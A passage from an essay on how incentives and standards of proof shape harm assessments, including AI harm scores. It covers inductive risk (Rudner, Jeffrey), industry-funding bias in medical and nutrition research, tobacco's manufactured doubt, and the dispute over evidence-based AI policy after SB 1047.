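Businesses that sell audits, monitoring or vulnerability scanning gain customers when more products count as dangerous. In software security, makers of flawed products lose from high scores, though they can often lower the scores by publishing details. News organisations gain readers by reporting large numbers, which may explain some of the headlines about Hurricane Maria's death toll. Even a developer may gain from a frightening assessment, because a model that could help build a weapon also sounds very capable. These are plausible inferences from incentives, but the evidence for them is much weaker than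 the evidence that tobacco companies worked to make harm look uncertain.

### Benefiting from a rule and causing it

A company can benefit from a rule it had no part in making. The MIT tracker rates unreported harm "Negligible", which makes any company whose harms go unreported look less harmful, but researchers at MIT wrote that rule. In *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) hold scientists themselves responsible for a demanding standard of proof. Oil companies gain from such a standard whether or not they asked for it.

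In a middle case, a company spreads a standard that somebody else invented. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe "industrial selection", where companies fund scientists who already hold convenient views, without telling them what to find. The scientists remain sincere, but they publish more and win more senior posts than colleagues without the money, so their methods become more common.

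To show that a company caused a rule, a critic needs evidence such as internal documents or a record of lobbying. Dates can help too, since a company can't have caused a rule that was in use before the company took an interest in it.

### The argument from inductive risk

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists must make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, although many scientists would say that the choice between a low and a high score should have nothing to do with anyone's interests. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers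 call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

The philosopher Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists examining slides of rat liver must decide whether borderline tissue counts as a tumour, and if they usually decide that it doesn't, the chemical being tested will look safer. An incident rater unsure whether to choose "Minor" or "Moderate" faces the same kind of choice.

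Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor has to decide whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey.

Suppose the vaccine batch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being contaminated. If infecting the monkey would be 100 times as bad as leaving it unprotected, the expected harm of using the vaccine is 0.1 (100 ÷ 1,000), compared with about 1 for withholding it, so the vet should use it. If infecting the child would be 10,000 times as bad as leaving the child unprotected, the expected harm of using it is 10, so the doctor should refuse. A scientist who just declares the batch safe or unsafe misleads one of them. Jeffrey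 points out that applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because it gives the wrong answer for every less demanding use. This is also a good argument against always scoring uncertain AI harms high.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted his view faced serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability to support it.

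*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but revives its conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. The form matters for harm scores because a rater may believe there is a 60 percent chance that a harm was minor and a 40 percent chance that it was severe, but can pick only one level on a five-level scale. Any level the rater picks leaves out some of that uncertainty, and the choice favours somebody.

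Jeffrey's advice is best where the format allows it, as in a report that can print a range and a best guess. A rater who can give only one score can still follow Rudner's advice to be precise about the value judgements an inquiry involves, for example by stating a rule for doubtful cases.

### Do funders' interests shift findings?

When evidence has to be judged, people with money at stake may judge it in their own favour. Researchers have tested this by comparing industry-funded studies with studies that industry didn't fund. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Katan's *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covers reviews of artificially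 sweetened drinks and body weight, and BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* covers 106 reviews of passive smoking.

| Finding favourable to industry | Measure | With industry funding or ties, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or device works | Risk ratio | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) |
| Drug or device does little harm | Risk ratio | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) |
| Drink has favourable health effects | Odds ratio | 4 to 8 |
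| Review favours sweetened drinks | Risk ratio | 17 (2.3–127) |
| Review finds passive smoking harmless | Odds ratio | 88 |

The largest numbers should be read with the most care. The figure of 17 comes from three favourable reviews out of four with sweetener-industry money, against one out of 23 without it. BMJ reports that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless, but 88 is an odds ratio and could mean a rise from 15 to 94 percent, which is about sixfold. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* shows a smaller gap between odds and risk. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials that industry funded alone and 80 percent of those it funded with others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9 but a risk ratio of only 1.15.

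Industry alone paid for 16 of the 35 drinks studies that tested an intervention. None of those 16 reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding were unrelated to the results, all seven would fall in the second group less than 1 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified data, since a company may fund only the studies it expects to produce favourable results.

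The comparison most relevant to harm scores has the weakest evidence. Cochrane describes the harm results of industry and other studies as "similar", but only four papers had made the comparison. The confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, and the best estimate is slightly higher than the one for benefits. These results neither show that sponsorship hides harm nor rule it out.

Cochrane also found that results and conclusions agreed less in industry-sponsored studies, so some of the shift may come from how authors describe their findings. Industry studies reported better blinding, but standard checks for bias found no other difference in method. In an exception to the general pattern, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the independent animal studies, although sponsored ones drew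 favourable conclusions somewhat more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28).

### How far this applies to AI

None of these comparisons concerns AI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) studies research on language technology, but its evidence of bias comes from medicine and nutrition. It adds that researchers' growing need for data and computing power makes them dependent on companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that industry-funded AI research reaches a wide audience, but does not show that the funding changes findings about harm.

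Research on social media offers a closer comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, employment or joint research, but only 20 percent of the papers mentioned one. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The researchers caution that they can't definitively show that funding redirected anyone's attention. If it did, it could have a large effect on harm scores even if every paper were accurate, because few people would be looking for harm caused by a platform's design.

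Companies can also demand stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. According to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, Meta accepted benefits to well-being at a significance level of 10 percent, while its collaborative studies of possible harm during the 2020 US election corrected for testing many outcomes. In one of those studies, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and the adjusted value was 0.076, so the researchers did not call the result significant. The adjusted value would still have met the 10 percent standard. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and separate studies may have good reasons for different standards. But if a company consistently tests benefits more leniently than harms, its product will look better than it is.

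The general lesson about incentives probably applies to AI, since developers run many of the tests of their own products, but the effect sizes don't carry over. A drug company wants its trials to show that a drug works, while an AI developer may want a model to look capable to customers and incapable to regulators, so it may have reasons to want both high and low test scores.

### Demanding more proof

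Companies can also try to influence the standard of proof. A 1969 document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the line "Doubt is our product". *The science of spin* uses "manufactured doubt" to mean deliberately misrepresenting evidence to promote an agenda, and also gives examples from asbestos, opioids and American football.

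Philip Morris went further and tried to set the standards for epidemiological evidence. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "sound science" and "good epidemiology"*, describe how the company used lawyers and public relations firms to promote "sound science", and recruited other industries to obscure its own role. Its European plans included a code of good epidemiological practice that would have made it impossible to conclude that second-hand smoke causes disease. For example, a rule that ignored every risk ratio below 2 would have this effect, because living with a smoker raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 20 to 30 percent. UCSF (2001) reports that seemingly independent seminars on such codes, all connected to Philip Morris, took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000.

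Casper and colleagues see similar rhetoric in the debate about AI. They quote three appeals for more evidence, one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill and the others from the tobacco and climate debates, and ask readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but honest sceptics and paid ones can use the same words. The case against Philip Morris rests on the company's own documents, and similar rhetoric is no substitute for that kind of evidence. AI companies have also published evidence that their own products might be dangerous, which tobacco companies seldom did.

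The evidence also differs. By the 1960s, researchers had linked smoking to many thousands of deaths, and the tobacco industry was denying a harm that had already happened. Many of the gravest AI risks lie in the future, so someone may sincerely ask for proof that nobody can supply in time.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The argument about how much proof to require became practical in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address. The reasoning is that such policies are costly and hard to reverse, so acting on a false alarm would do lasting damage.

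Casper and colleagues reply that existing evidence is biased because researchers study what is easy to measure, companies choose what to disclose, and there is no data on unprecedented disasters before they happen. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine flights without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. At 95 percent confidence, they are consistent with a risk as high as 28 percent per flight, because a shuttle with that risk would still survive nine flights about 5 percent of the time (0.72^9).

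For Casper and colleagues, the right response to weak evidence depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, and judged in February 2025 that the European Union fully met nine and the United States one.

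They also answer the objection that paperwork leads to stricter laws later. If it does, they argue, that will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive, and a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a convincing reply to that objection, but they are less convincing when they call the downside of requiring some companies to do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", because requiring companies to report whatever they find can discourage them from looking.

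Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, and several listed their company roles when they restated their case in 2025. By then they were also recommending that governments make large developers disclose more about their safety practices and monitor harm after release. The two sides therefore agree on much of what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. They could still disagree about requiring official approval before release, which produces evidence but can also keep a product off the market.

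Sunstein objects to strong forms of precaution, under which regulators must act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids all risky steps forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice losses more readily than benefits they never received. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation but wants regulators to look at all the effects of a decision.

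Benefits and harms should be scored in the same way. Suppose a medical chatbot probably prevents 50 deaths a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 200, and probably causes 30, with a range of 5 to 150. Judged by the best guesses, it is worth keeping, though not by much. An official who compares the lower bound for harm with the best guess for benefits will see 5 deaths caused against 50 prevented and think the case for keeping it is overwhelming. One who compares the upper bound for harm with the lower bound for benefits will see 150 caused against 10 prevented and want to ban it.

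### Telling caution from understatement

A low figure is more credible as caution if its source says which way it is likely to be wrong. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues did this for their count of industry ties. They compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14 percent of the years of company funding listed on the CVs. They therefore call their figures "highly conservative", meaning low. Dividing the 49 percent by 0.14 would not correct it, because the result would be 350 percent, and many of the missing ties probably belong to people already in the count. But readers know that the figure is more likely to be too low than too high, at least under the study's broad definition of a tie.

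A warning in the methods section does little good if later readers take the bound for a best estimate. Checking whether they do requires following the number into the headline, risk assessment or database that repeats it. Authors can confuse the two as well. The same study estimates that about 80 percent of the papers had an industry tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, with an interval of 74 to 85 percent. It concludes that no more than one in five is expected to be independent, although the low end of the interval would leave 26 percent independent.

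The effect of a low score also depends on whether another step adds a safety margin. A low estimate of exposure to a chemical may do no damage if a toxicologist has already divided the safe dose by 100. California's law adds no margin, because it compares the harm directly with the threshold.

The last check is who bears the consequences of an error. An insurer that underestimates its claims pays for the mistake itself, so it has a good reason to be accurate. An assessor who reports the 5th percentile acts as if overcounting were 19 times as bad as undercounting, and the people left out of the count would probably choose a different ratio. When the people who pick a low figure also gain from it, that is a good reason to have somebody else check it, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong. In the payroll case, the developer decides whether its own incident is large enough to report, and the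 6,000 customers bear the consequences if it decides wrongly.
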